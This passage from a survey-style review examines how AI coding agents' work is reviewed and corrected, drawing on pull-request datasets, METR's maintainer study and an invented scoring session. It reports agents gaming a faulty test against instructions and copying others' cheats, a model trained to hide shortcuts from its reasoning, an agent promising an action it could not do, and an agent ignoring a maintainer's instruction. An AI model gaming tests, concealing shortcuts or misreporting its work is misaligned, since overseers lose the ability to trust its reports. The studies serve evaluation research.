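In the benchmarks above, researchers wrote both the requests and the tests. On GitHub, coding agents submit changes to working projects, whose maintainers decide what to ask for and when to end the review. Pull-request records show how people respond to an agent's mistakes, but seldom whether those mistakes were actually fixed.

### What AIDev contains

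*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset behind most of this research. The dataset lists 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 public repositories up to 1 August 2025. OpenAI Codex opened 87% of them, and GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code opened the rest. For 33,596 pull requests in the more popular repositories, the dataset also includes review comments, each version of the code and a timeline of events.

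AIDev identifies an agent by signs such as a branch name beginning with "codex/", a bot account, or a line crediting Claude as co-author. These signs don't prove that the agent wrote all the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) checked 325 merged pull requests by hand in *Will It Survive?*. The agent had made every substantive change in 67% of them, the agent and a person had both contributed in 22%, and a person had made all the changes in 6%. The rest were unclear. A correction in a pull request attributed to an agent may therefore be a developer's work.

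The dataset also excludes private repositories and agent-written code that developers submitted without any of these signs. It doesn't include the conversation between a developer and an agent before the pull request opened, where many of the turns may have taken place. All five agents have changed since August 2025, so the results below describe older versions.

### Four outcomes of a review comment

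Suppose an agent submits the online shop's first fix, which returns zero when a customer has no orders. A reviewer comments that the page will still crash for a customer whose only order is unpaid. The comment can have four outcomes, which researchers need to count separately:

| Outcome | What happens | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comment answered | The agent replies that it has fixed the problem | The code is the same as before |
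| Code changed | The agent edits the function | The edit hides the crash but returns the wrong value |
| Change merged | A maintainer adds the code to the project | The maintainer overlooked the comment or misjudged the edit |
| Fault gone | The function gives the right result for every customer without paid orders | Nothing, as far as this fault is concerned |

One outcome doesn't guarantee the next, and they can occur out of order. An agent may fix the fault without replying, or a developer may close the pull request and fix the fault elsewhere. Li and colleagues note that some agents can't respond to review comments. An unanswered comment is therefore weak evidence that the fault remains.

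### What counts as a round

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation is a thread of comments on one block of changed code. People started 116,874 conversations about human-written code and 6,519 about agent-written code. AI reviewers started the rest, nearly all about human-written code.

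The study reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds when they review AI-written code than when they review human-written code. But a "round" here means a single comment, not a cycle of review and revision. Threads that people started about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase implies about 1.97 for AI-written code, or roughly one extra comment for every five threads.

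Zhong and colleagues also say that 99.8% of the threads about human-written code ended after the "initial round" of human review, but that 48.9% had multiple rounds. These figures seem to contradict each other because, for the first one, they count an unbroken series of human comments as one step. A long argument between a human reviewer and a human author is therefore a single round, but if the author is an agent, its first reply begins a new step. This is why two thirds of the threads about agents' code appear to continue past the first step, while almost none of the threads about human-written code do.

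A related code change followed in 47.6% of the threads about human-written code, but in only 17.5% of those about agents' code. The same counting method affects this comparison, because the 17.5% includes only changes in threads that ended before the agent replied. If an agent corrected the code and then replied "fixed", the correction wouldn't count. About a third of the threads about agents' code ended before the agent replied, and roughly half of those led to a change, similar to the rate for human-written code. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents act on fewer comments.

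Zhong and colleagues also counted a change only if it was still in the code when a maintainer merged the pull request. If the maintainer closed the pull request without merging it, the thread counted as having no related change, even if the agent had done what the reviewer asked. Their measure therefore combines two of the four outcomes, "code changed" and "change merged".

Some long threads are only partly about the code. In one 16-turn thread, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes to a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't open one. The reviewer wished it had said so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

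### More comments, but similar revisions

An earlier study, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared 567 pull requests that developers had made using Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had made without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Of those merged, 54.9% of the Claude Code pull requests and 58.5% of the others needed no revision. Among the merged pull requests that did need revision, the effort, measured by the number of commits, lines and files changed, didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

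Both results can be true because Zhong and colleagues counted comments, while Watanabe and colleagues measured changes to the code. A reviewer may need to write slightly more to get the same revision from an agent. The later comparison by Zhong and colleagues identified agents by their account names, so a pull request a developer opened with Claude Code under their own name would count as human-written. The two studies therefore largely cover different ways of using agents.

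Watanabe and colleagues could also have missed a small difference. Their percentages imply about 214 revised pull requests in each group, which is too few to rule out a difference of around 12% when the amount of revision varies widely.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) is a larger comparison of 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, matched by Python project and period. The agents' pull requests received an average of 2.24 comments, compared with 1.54 for people's, but the median was one in both groups. A few long discussions account for much of the difference. Devin's pull requests had more comments and commits than the matched human ones, while Codex's had fewer of both.

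In one of Devin's pull requests, a maintainer told it not to edit a certain file, but its next revision left some of the edits in place. The maintainer replied, "you still edited the file", asked Devin to undo everything, and merged the change only after another revision. An evaluator who checked only whether Devin had responded to the first comment would have recorded a success.

### Suggestions and code quality

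Reviewers can also write replacement code in a comment for the author to apply. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 56.5% of such suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so projects adopted about 14,500 from each group. These figures compare reviewers rather than authors, and they provide little evidence of how people or agents revise AI-written code.

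An unadopted suggestion may still have identified a real fault. The researchers examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. The proposed code was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% a developer had applied a different fix. In another 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no corresponding commit. Adoption rates can therefore undercount useful criticism, and replies can wrongly suggest that the code was fixed.

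Zhong and colleagues calculated 111 measures of code size and structure before and after 8,985 adopted suggestions. On average, AI suggestions added 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for human suggestions. Complexity, which depends on the number of branches in the code, rose slightly after AI suggestions and fell slightly after human ones.

These differences are too small to show that AI suggestions made the code meaningfully worse. A repair can also increase both measures. The full fix for the shop, for example, adds a line and a branch to check for customers with no paid orders. The researchers acknowledge that their measures don't show whether code is likely to contain faults.

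### When AI reviews AI-written code

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents in public GitHub records up to April 2026. They used a stricter test of agent authorship than AIDev did and discarded pull requests whose only evidence was a matching branch name. At least 8.8% of the remaining pull requests received a review from an AI product. Most of these reviews came from the product that wrote the code, and only 1.6% of the pull requests received a review from a different AI product.

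AI review is much more common in some projects. AI reviewers started 56% of the threads that Zhong and colleagues collected, but the study included only projects with at least 100 pull requests with AI reviews. An average across GitHub is therefore a poor estimate for projects that have deliberately adopted these tools.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared the comments that CodeRabbit, an AI review product, left on different agents' code. CodeRabbit labelled 49% of its comments on Copilot's code as potential issues, compared with 30% on Codex's. The two agents may have received different tasks, and nobody checked whether the comments were correct, so the difference doesn't show that Copilot made more mistakes. The researchers also didn't measure whether the reviews led to fixes.

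Zhong and colleagues found 928 threads in which an AI reviewer commented first on an agent's code, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own work. A related change followed the AI's first comments and reached the merged code in 30.9% of the threads, compared with 24.5% for AI reviews of human-written code. These reviews therefore sometimes lead to changes, but the figures don't show how many of the changes removed a fault or whether a model can reliably find its own mistakes.

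### Who writes the later fixes

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for fixes after a merge by searching for later pull requests labeled "fix" that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days. Two people and a language model then judged whether each one corrected something the earlier pull request had introduced.

Of 4,505 merged pull requests by agents, 22.9% had a possible follow-up fix, but only 4.5% had one that passed this check. Counting every possible fix would have overstated the rate about fivefold. Over a shared observation period, the confirmed rate was 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same repositories, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

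The agent that did the original work submitted 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, people submitted 27.4%, and other agents submitted the rest. The original agent's share was 95% for Copilot and 59% for Codex. These figures show only who submitted the fix. A developer may have noticed the fault and asked the agent to correct it, as an assistant's user would.

The 203 pull requests had 263 confirmed fixes, so some needed more than one. A second fix might mean the first one failed, or it might correct a separate fault.

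Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared pull requests in the same repository, adjusting for the number of files, and found that those with ten times as many commits before the merge had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. The number of commits isn't the number of review rounds, and difficult changes probably need more work both before and after a merge. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that code is safer because it has been revised more.

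### How long agents' code survives

Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines of code written by agents and people in the same 215 repositories until the end of 2025. Later commits changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the people's. The rate of change was 17% lower for agents' code over the whole period, but no different in the first two weeks. This analysis weighted every pull request equally. When every line was weighted equally instead, a few very large pull requests dominated, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

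The researchers also used commit messages to estimate why the code had changed. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5% of those that changed human lines, a negligible difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as evidence that agents' code, unlike human code, is corrected more often than it is adapted to a new environment. In the revised results, corrections are more common than adaptations for both agents' and human code.

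Such classifications can easily go wrong. The researchers used "auth" as a keyword for security work, but a substring search also matches "Co-authored-by", which agents often add to their commits. That mistake would have raised the share of testing and security changes to agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%.

A line can survive without being correct. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed lines in 120 TypeScript projects and found that about a quarter disappeared with their file or in a large edit. Only about a fifth changed in small, local edits, which are more likely to include repairs. In the shop, the check for an empty list might survive for years if a developer fixed the second crash by adding another check below it. The first check would look successful even though it was only a partial fix.

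This also helps explain how agents' pull requests can receive more fixes even though their lines change no sooner. A fix may add code without changing any existing lines, or change only one line out of several hundred. The studies also used different samples and followed the code for different periods.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bug fixes back to the commits that had added the faulty lines. Agents' pull requests contained such commits about as often as people's, or slightly less often. But in an earlier test of the tracing software they used, only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a bug. So many false matches could make a real difference between agents and people hard to detect. The results make a very large difference in later faults unlikely, but they can't establish that agents and people are equally reliable.

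### Which changes reach a reviewer

Agents and people work on different mixes of tasks. In the sample that Watanabe and colleagues classified, 18.8% of the Claude Code pull requests involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, even though the same developers submitted both. The mix also differs between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) classified the pull requests in AIDev's smaller set, where bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's pull requests and 20% of Codex's.

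Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, calculated the results of review for the same set:

| Agent | Share merged | Median time until merged or closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | About 2 hours |
| Devin | 53.8% | About 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

The ranking partly reflects how people use the products. According to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, a developer reviews Codex's work before opening a pull request. By then, the developer may have corrected it several times or discarded a bad attempt, and neither would appear in the record. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that Copilot opens a pull request after a maintainer assigns it an issue, so more of its failures are public. A difference in merge rates can therefore reflect where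 review takes place as well as how good the code is.

Only 7,408 of these 33,596 pull requests (22%) received a written comment from a person. Reviewers can approve code without commenting, so the share with some human review is probably higher. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. As with quick approvals at Google, a lack of objections doesn't show that the code was right.

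Reviewers also choose which code to spend time on. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that reviewers were more willing to review a change with a clear purpose, evidence that it worked and a person responsible for it. They were more likely to postpone or reject changes without these, but they didn't reject code simply because AI had written it. The pull requests that received detailed reviews may therefore have been better prepared than the rest.

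Leaving out abandoned work creates another bias. A developer closed one Codex pull request after about five weeks with the feature still incomplete, writing that "Codex did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". A study of only merged code would miss all of that revision. But a closed pull request doesn't always mean the agent failed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study that found clear agent failures in only 35.7% of rejected pull requests. Others may be rejected because, for example, someone else has already solved the problem.

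To measure correction more fairly, researchers could take a random sample of all the pull requests that agents opened, including those that nobody reviewed or merged. They would need to test every saved version for the faults that people reported, and also write new tests for the unreviewed code, because no one may have noticed its faults.

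## Where the comparison with a human reviewer or partner fails

Most researchers have studied human programmers and AI assistants separately, with different tasks and measures. A few have compared human pairs directly with people who use an assistant.

### Comparing partners directly

GitHub advertised its assistant Copilot as "your AI pair programmer". *Is AI the better programming partner?* (Ma, Wu and Koedinger, 2023) reviewed the early research on this comparison and found mixed results for both human pairs and human-AI pairs. In one experiment, for example, developers finished a task 55.8% faster with Copilot than alone, while another found no significant difference in how many finished in the time allowed.

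The studies of Copilot also used weaker measures. One counted added lines as productivity and lines deleted in the next session as a sign of poor quality, although a Copilot user can add many lines by pressing one key. No study had compared human pairs, people with an assistant and people working alone on the same task.

People can spend similar shares of their time on different activities. Human pairs spent about a third of their time mainly communicating. Copilot users spent about 34% of theirs on what Ma, Wu and Koedinger treat as the equivalent: thinking about and checking suggestions (22.4%) and writing prompts (11.6%). But a Copilot user has no second person to check the answer.

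Some researchers call the likeness between AI assistance and pair programming superficial because the conversation that makes human pairs effective disappears. Ma, Wu and Koedinger reply that they use the term "pair programming" only because both partners work on the same task and device, and that the comparison can suggest better tools. This justifies borrowing questions from research on human pairs, but not assuming that its results apply to AI assistants. The objection about conversation applied mainly to code-completion tools, and current assistants can discuss the code.

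Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few experiments that directly compare human pairs with programmers using an AI assistant, reported in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*. They randomly assigned 19 students, 12 to work in pairs and seven to work alone with Copilot. Everyone spent 45 minutes filling in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. At the time, Copilot used Codex, an early model, and mostly offered code for the programmer to accept or ignore.

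The researchers divided each recording into episodes, which began when someone needed or offered knowledge. Pairs averaged 35 episodes per session and Copilot users 18, but a pair has two people with gaps in their knowledge, so the rates per person were almost equal. The Copilot users had to think aloud, and the researchers may have missed episodes that these users didn't put into words.

The clearest difference was that episodes with Copilot were more than twice as likely to end with someone accepting a contribution without fully understanding it. Copilot users had about half as many episodes, so per session they accepted about as many contributions this way as pairs did, or slightly more, but they worked through fewer until they understood them.

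Human partners had weaknesses too. About an eighth of their episodes ended because they got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot. People also sometimes trust each other without checking, like the developer who said "Yeah, sure" to a plan he couldn't judge. Welter and colleagues studied knowledge transfer rather than code correctness, so the suggestions people accepted without checking may have been right. Still, their results are a reason not to treat a user's acceptance as equivalent to a reviewer's approval.

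### Refusing a wrong correction

An assistant can also accept feedback too readily. Suppose a reviewer mistakenly tells the online shop's programmer to include unpaid orders in the average. A human programmer can explain why the comment is wrong. In Porter and colleagues' study, 22% of the issues raised at inspections led to no change. An assistant that always complies would make the change and cause a regression.

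Scoring assistants by the share of review comments they address can therefore rank the worse one higher. If 20 of 100 comments are wrong, an assistant that follows all of them scores 100%, while one that follows only the 80 correct ones scores 80%, even though its code is better.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something similar with coding agents. For each problem, one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. The faulty test was therefore like a mistaken reviewer, and the agent could object by stopping and explaining. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the test.

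Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents (44%) cheated after reading that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

When agents could see an accepted cheat, a note admitting that the test was wrong reduced cheating from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Because models vary this much, compliance with a wrong correction is not a fixed difference between people and models. Vaid tested no people, so the experiments can't show how many programmers would have given in under the same pressure.

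Unlike a test, a reviewer's comment usually gives a reason, which might make a mistaken comment more persuasive. To check this, an evaluator could write correct and incorrect comments about the same programs, in the same style, and report how often the assistant acts on the correct ones and how often it rejects the incorrect ones. Reporting only the second rate would favour an assistant that rejects every comment.

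### Rejected code that other agents copy

When human reviewers reject a change, they keep it out of the shared code, but the author, other programmers and other agents may still see it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. For each cheat, a new agent then saw it in the team's record with the reviewer's verdict, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) cheated.

Seeing the cheat may not explain all 59 cases. The experiment had no comparison group that saw an empty record, and elsewhere in the study between 0% and 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated without seeing an example. Other experiments controlled for this by showing the same cheat marked as accepted, rejected, or accepted and later reversed, or with no label. The odds of copying it were about 22 times as high when it was marked as accepted as in the other three conditions. Most agents still copied a cheat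 marked as rejected.

One explanation is that a rejected cheat still shows the agent how to pass a test that every correct program fails. People can also learn methods from rejected work, and Vaid cites research showing that they break rules more often after seeing signs that others have. Agents and people may therefore differ only in degree here.

An honest agent's warning worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted. Where the objection appeared also mattered. In another experiment, an honest agent left a note in the record, instead of the chat, explaining why it had stopped. The note barely changed the number of agents that cheated (78 of 84, compared with 81 without it).

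Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. How far cheating spread depended heavily on the task. On one problem, when honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The AI reviewer caught 99% of the cheats, but a third of the agents that came next still cheated. An evaluator should measure the reviewer's catch rate and the later agents' cheating rate separately, because a single score for the reviewer would combine them. The evaluator should also record which rejected attempts each agent could see.

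### Two reviewers, or the same reviewer twice

A second reviewer helps most by finding faults that the first one missed. If each reviewer finds 60% of the faults, independently of the other, together they find 84%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same faults, they still find only 60%.

Capture-recapture would hide this problem. Suppose a program has 20 faults and two copies of a model find the same 12. The estimated total is 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, which suggests that no faults remain, although eight do.

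Real copies won't overlap this completely, because models give varied answers. But the answers can be repetitive, and Chen and colleagues found duplicate patches in their experiment with gpt-3.5-turbo.

The author and reviewer in Vaid's experiment were both gpt-5.6-luna, yet the reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. A model can therefore recognise a problem in code that another copy of it wrote, at least when the two are given different roles. These cheats may have been unusually easy to spot, since many would have contained a test's expected answer. Two copies might be much more likely to overlook the same mistake in a calculation.

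For ordinary mistakes in *3DCodeEdit*, the strong models did about as well with their own reviews as with another model's, but Qwen3.8-27B did much better with GPT-6-luna's reviews than with its own. GPT-6-luna may have noticed different mistakes or been a better reviewer, and the success rates don't show which.

People don't miss faults independently either. In Zhao's debugging experiment, most of the students working alone failed to fix the same two faults. At the other extreme, Porter and colleagues' inspection teams found almost no defects in common. The amount of overlap depends on the people, the code and what counts as a defect.

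An evaluator can measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap by planting known faults and counting those that both miss. If each reviewer misses 40% and their misses are independent, both should miss about 16%. If both actually miss 30%, the second review adds much less than that reviewer's individual score suggests. The evaluator should compare faults of similar difficulty, because even independent reviewers tend to miss the same hard ones.

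### What carries over to the next round

A human author can learn something in one review and use it in the next project. Welter and colleagues saw a small example of this. Most participants using Copilot had never worked with the task's database library and forgot to add the command that saves changes. When Copilot suggested the command in one function, participants realised that every other function that changed the database needed it too.

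In that case, the person learned from the assistant, but the assistant's model doesn't change during a session, so it can use an earlier correction only if the conversation or a saved file still contains it. Vaid tested how much this matters by giving agents a second problem with an empty team record. When the conversation continued from the first problem, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was empty.

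In another experiment, a new agent received only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. The notes left out most of whatever had encouraged the cheating. That helped here, but notes might also leave out a useful correction. The experiment didn't test that possibility.

An evaluator can remove an assistant's memory and repeat the session, as Adnan and Kuhn did when they cleared the conversation after failed revisions, but can't do this with a human author. This practical difference remains even though a saved instruction can give an assistant something like a lasting memory and people forget things too. Evaluators should therefore report what an assistant could remember alongside its repair and damage rates.

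Developers can also use feedback to train a model, which changes how it behaves in later conversations. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts reduced the use of shortcut-related words in the model's reasoning by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

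If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions accurately reflect how many there were, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned ones would have concluded that shortcuts had become less common. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

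This result concerns training. A user who criticises an assistant's reasoning during a session doesn't retrain the model, so the result doesn't show that such criticism teaches it to hide shortcuts. It does show why an evaluator shouldn't rely on a model's own account to count shortcuts. People's accounts can be unreliable too, as El Emam and colleagues warned about inspectors on late projects.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

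Reviewers often know things about a project that aren't in the request or the tests. In the online shop, everyone might know that new code should use an existing function to format prices. If an assistant writes its own version, the code could pass every test and a reviewer could still reasonably object.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how often this kind of gap appears (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with tests to grade each solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They weren't told who had written the patches, and they decided whether they would merge each one or request changes.

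The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average score was still 24 percentage points lower than their average test score.

Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Together, the two gaps imply that about 57% of the models' attempts passed the tests, but maintainers would have merged only about 22%. That is roughly two in five of the patches that passed, compared with about two in three of the human-written patches.

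The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 15 and 30 points. A gap remains throughout this range, but an evaluator shouldn't treat 24 points as exact.

Unwritten requirements explain only some of the rejections. The maintainers rejected some patches for verbose code or for not following the project's standards, and others because they didn't solve the issue or broke other code. Better tests might have caught many in the second group. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality, so the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed.

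The comparison with people wasn't equal either. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human authors could usually revise their patches. METR says better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement to include tests, which made the review easier for the models. A fairer experiment would let the models revise their patches after the first review and count how many comments each accepted patch needed.

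The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the hardest part of the FrontierCode benchmark, according to a blog post by Hyrax (2026). Cognition, the company behind Devin, published the benchmark in June 2026, and more than 20 maintainers helped write its criteria for code they would merge. The tasks were chosen to be hard, so we can't tell from this score whether the gap has grown or shrunk since the study.

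Tests can also be stricter than a maintainer would be. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that open-source issues and pull requests often come out of long discussions. The issue, the final code and the tests may not match, and a test written for one solution can reject another that is equally good. This seemed uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers found a valid patch that the tests had rejected in only one of 27 issues. But in a benchmark with many such tests, a model could lose points because it was never shown what people had agreed in those discussions.

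Human newcomers lack this knowledge too, and a team can write some of it down for an assistant. A fair test would be to give the same project instructions to a model and a programmer new to the project, then ask maintainers to review the code from both without knowing which wrote it.

### Which differences change the measure

Some of these differences make a measure used for human review or pairing invalid for assistants, while others leave it valid but prevent an evaluator from reusing the numbers from human studies. A measure usually carries over if it compares the code with known faults or a reliable oracle, and is less likely to if it depends on how an author or reviewer behaves.

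| Difference | What changes | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Users accept more suggestions on trust | The measure, if it treats acceptance as evidence of correctness | Results on held-out tests after the user accepts the code |
| An assistant may obey wrong comments | The measure, if it counts comments addressed | Correct comments acted on and wrong comments refused |
| Training can change which shortcuts a model mentions | The measure, if it relies on the model's own account | Shortcuts found in the code |
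| Copies of a model may miss the same faults | The measure, if it estimates remaining faults from overlap | Planted faults that both reviewers miss |
| An assistant's memory depends on its context | Only the numbers | Repair and damage rates, with and without the earlier conversation |
| Agents may copy rejected code | Only the numbers | Damage rates, with and without the rejected code in view |

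Whether unwritten requirements undermine a comparison of human and AI patches depends on how the patches are judged. If maintainers review both under the same conditions, acceptance rate measures the same thing for both, and only the numbers differ. But if an evaluator compares human patches that passed review with AI patches that passed tests, the two sets of patches have met different standards.

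## One session scored by different measures

This session is invented. A program for the online shop has ten faults, A to J, and a user works on it with an assistant for three turns. The user reports only what they notice, while the evaluator knows all ten faults and has extra tests for each.

In turn 1, the user reports the symptoms of A, B, C and D, and all four symptoms disappear. The assistant fixes A, the crash for customers with no paid orders, along with B and C. It fixes D only in part. The shop had rejected a customer called José, and it now accepts "é" but not "ü" or "ñ". One of the assistant's edits also introduces a new fault, K. In turn 2, the user reports E, F and K. The assistant fixes all three, but it rewrites a function and deletes the check that had fixed A. In turn 3, the user reports A again, and the assistant restores the check.

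| Turn | Faults reported | Result | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | 10 (A–J) |
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B and C fixed, D partly fixed, K introduced | 8 (D–K) |
| 2 | E, F, K | All three fixed, A returns | 6 (A, D, G–J) |
| 3 | A | A fixed again | 5 (D, G–J) |

### What each measure reports

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported symptoms cleared | 8 of 8 |
| Distinct reported faults gone at the end | 6 of 7 (all but D) |
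| Reported faults fixed fully and lastingly at the first attempt | 5 of 7 (B, C, E, F, K) |
| Regressions | 2 (K and the return of A) |
| Faults left | 5 |
| Final tests, using only the inputs the user reported | 100% |
| Final tests, using thorough tests of the ten original faults | 5 of 10 faults gone |
| Final verdict on the whole program | Wrong |
| Score that stops at the first regression | 0 or 1 of 3 turns |
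| Repair and damage rates for the whole program | 0 of 3, and undefined |

A final test score can range from perfect to failing, depending on the tests. No final score reflects K or the return of A, because the assistant had fixed both by the end.

A score that stops at the first regression gives no credit if the tests cover the behaviour that K broke. If they cover only the failures reported so far, the session passes turn 1 and scoring stops at turn 2, when A returns. Either way, the score leaves out the repair in turn 3.

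Wang-Lin and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes every hidden test. By that rule, this program is never correct, so its repair rate is zero. Its damage rate is undefined because no turn starts with a correct program.

An evaluator can calculate the rates for individual faults instead. The program has ten faults before turn 1, eight before turn 2 and six before turn 3, or 24 opportunities for a repair. The assistant makes seven full repairs, a rate of 29%. But this rate depends on both the user finding faults and the assistant repairing them. The user reports a fault on 8 of the 24 occasions (33%), and the assistant fully repairs seven of those eight (88%). A low repair rate may therefore mean only that the user missed most of the faults.

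To measure damage, the evaluator can count how often repaired faults return. Three could have returned in turn 2 and five in turn 3. One did, so the rate is one in eight. This rate can't include K, because nobody can count the faults that an edit might have introduced but didn't. The evaluator can report K separately, as one new fault in three turns.

The number of reports falls from four to three to one, which looks like convergence. Harel and Kantorowitz's formula, which divides the faults found so far by the number of reviews, gives an estimate of 8 / 3, or about 2.7, remaining faults. If the evaluator counts the two reports about A as one fault, the estimate drops to 2.3, further below the true figure of five. The formula was designed for reviewers who read all the code, but this user sees only symptoms.

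### What to record

A multi-turn test needs six kinds of record to tell these results apart. Four have counterparts in programmers' ordinary work, and the other two come only from research on programmers.

| What to record | Closest human practice | What it shows in the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| The fate of each fault after every turn | The moderator's error list and follow-up in formal inspection | A was fixed, came back and was fixed again |
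| Held-out variants of each reported failure | None in routine work, but Müller used a large held-out test set | D is only partly fixed |
| Cumulative tests | Regression testing | A returned, and K appeared if the tests cover what it broke |
| The source of feedback | Named review comments and logs of automated checks | All the feedback came from the user |
| Fresh attempts at equal cost | None in routine work, but researchers use nominal pairs | Whether three turns did better than starting again |
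| A search for faults after the session | Testing after the last review | G, H, I and J were never found |

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) comes close to recording what happens to each bug, although it scores only the finished program. Its programs contain up to four planted bugs. To score a model's fix for one bug, the researchers repair all the others with the known fixes, insert the model's edit and run the tests. A model can therefore get credit for one repair even if its program still fails. In 39.2% of a sample of failed programs that contained some correct edits, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new error.

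Scoring each bug and scoring the whole program can also lead to different comparisons of the same models. On 484 programs with larger bugs, GPT-5.5 passed all the tests 84.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 75.8%, yet each fixed about 83% of the individual bugs. Part of the difference may arise because the per-bug score can miss a valid repair when a model rewrites the surrounding code. Giving each bug its own tests avoids this problem because the tests work no matter how the assistant rearranges the program.

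Evaluators usually have to write the held-out variants themselves. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 80% of these faults, exactly one of the project's tests exposed the fault. If an evaluator shows that test to the assistant, no other test is left to reveal a partial fix.

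*FeedbackEval* (2025) shows a simple way to handle the source of feedback. It pairs each of its 572 repair tasks with one of six types of feedback and gives the model the same type in all three rounds, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the type of feedback. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (2026) cites surveys that found unclear procedures can exaggerate the benefit of self-correction.

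The record should also show whether each report was correct, especially if a model plays the user. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models a specification and a piece of code describing a digital circuit, and asked whether the code was correct. Across 114 pairs of correct and faulty designs, the models missed 59 faults but rejected correct code 325 times. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, while GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8%. If GPT-4.1 played the user, an assistant would spend many turns on faults that don't exist and could damage correct code in each of them.

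The fresh attempts should have the same budget as the session, including the cost of feedback, and the same rule for stopping.

### Searching after the session

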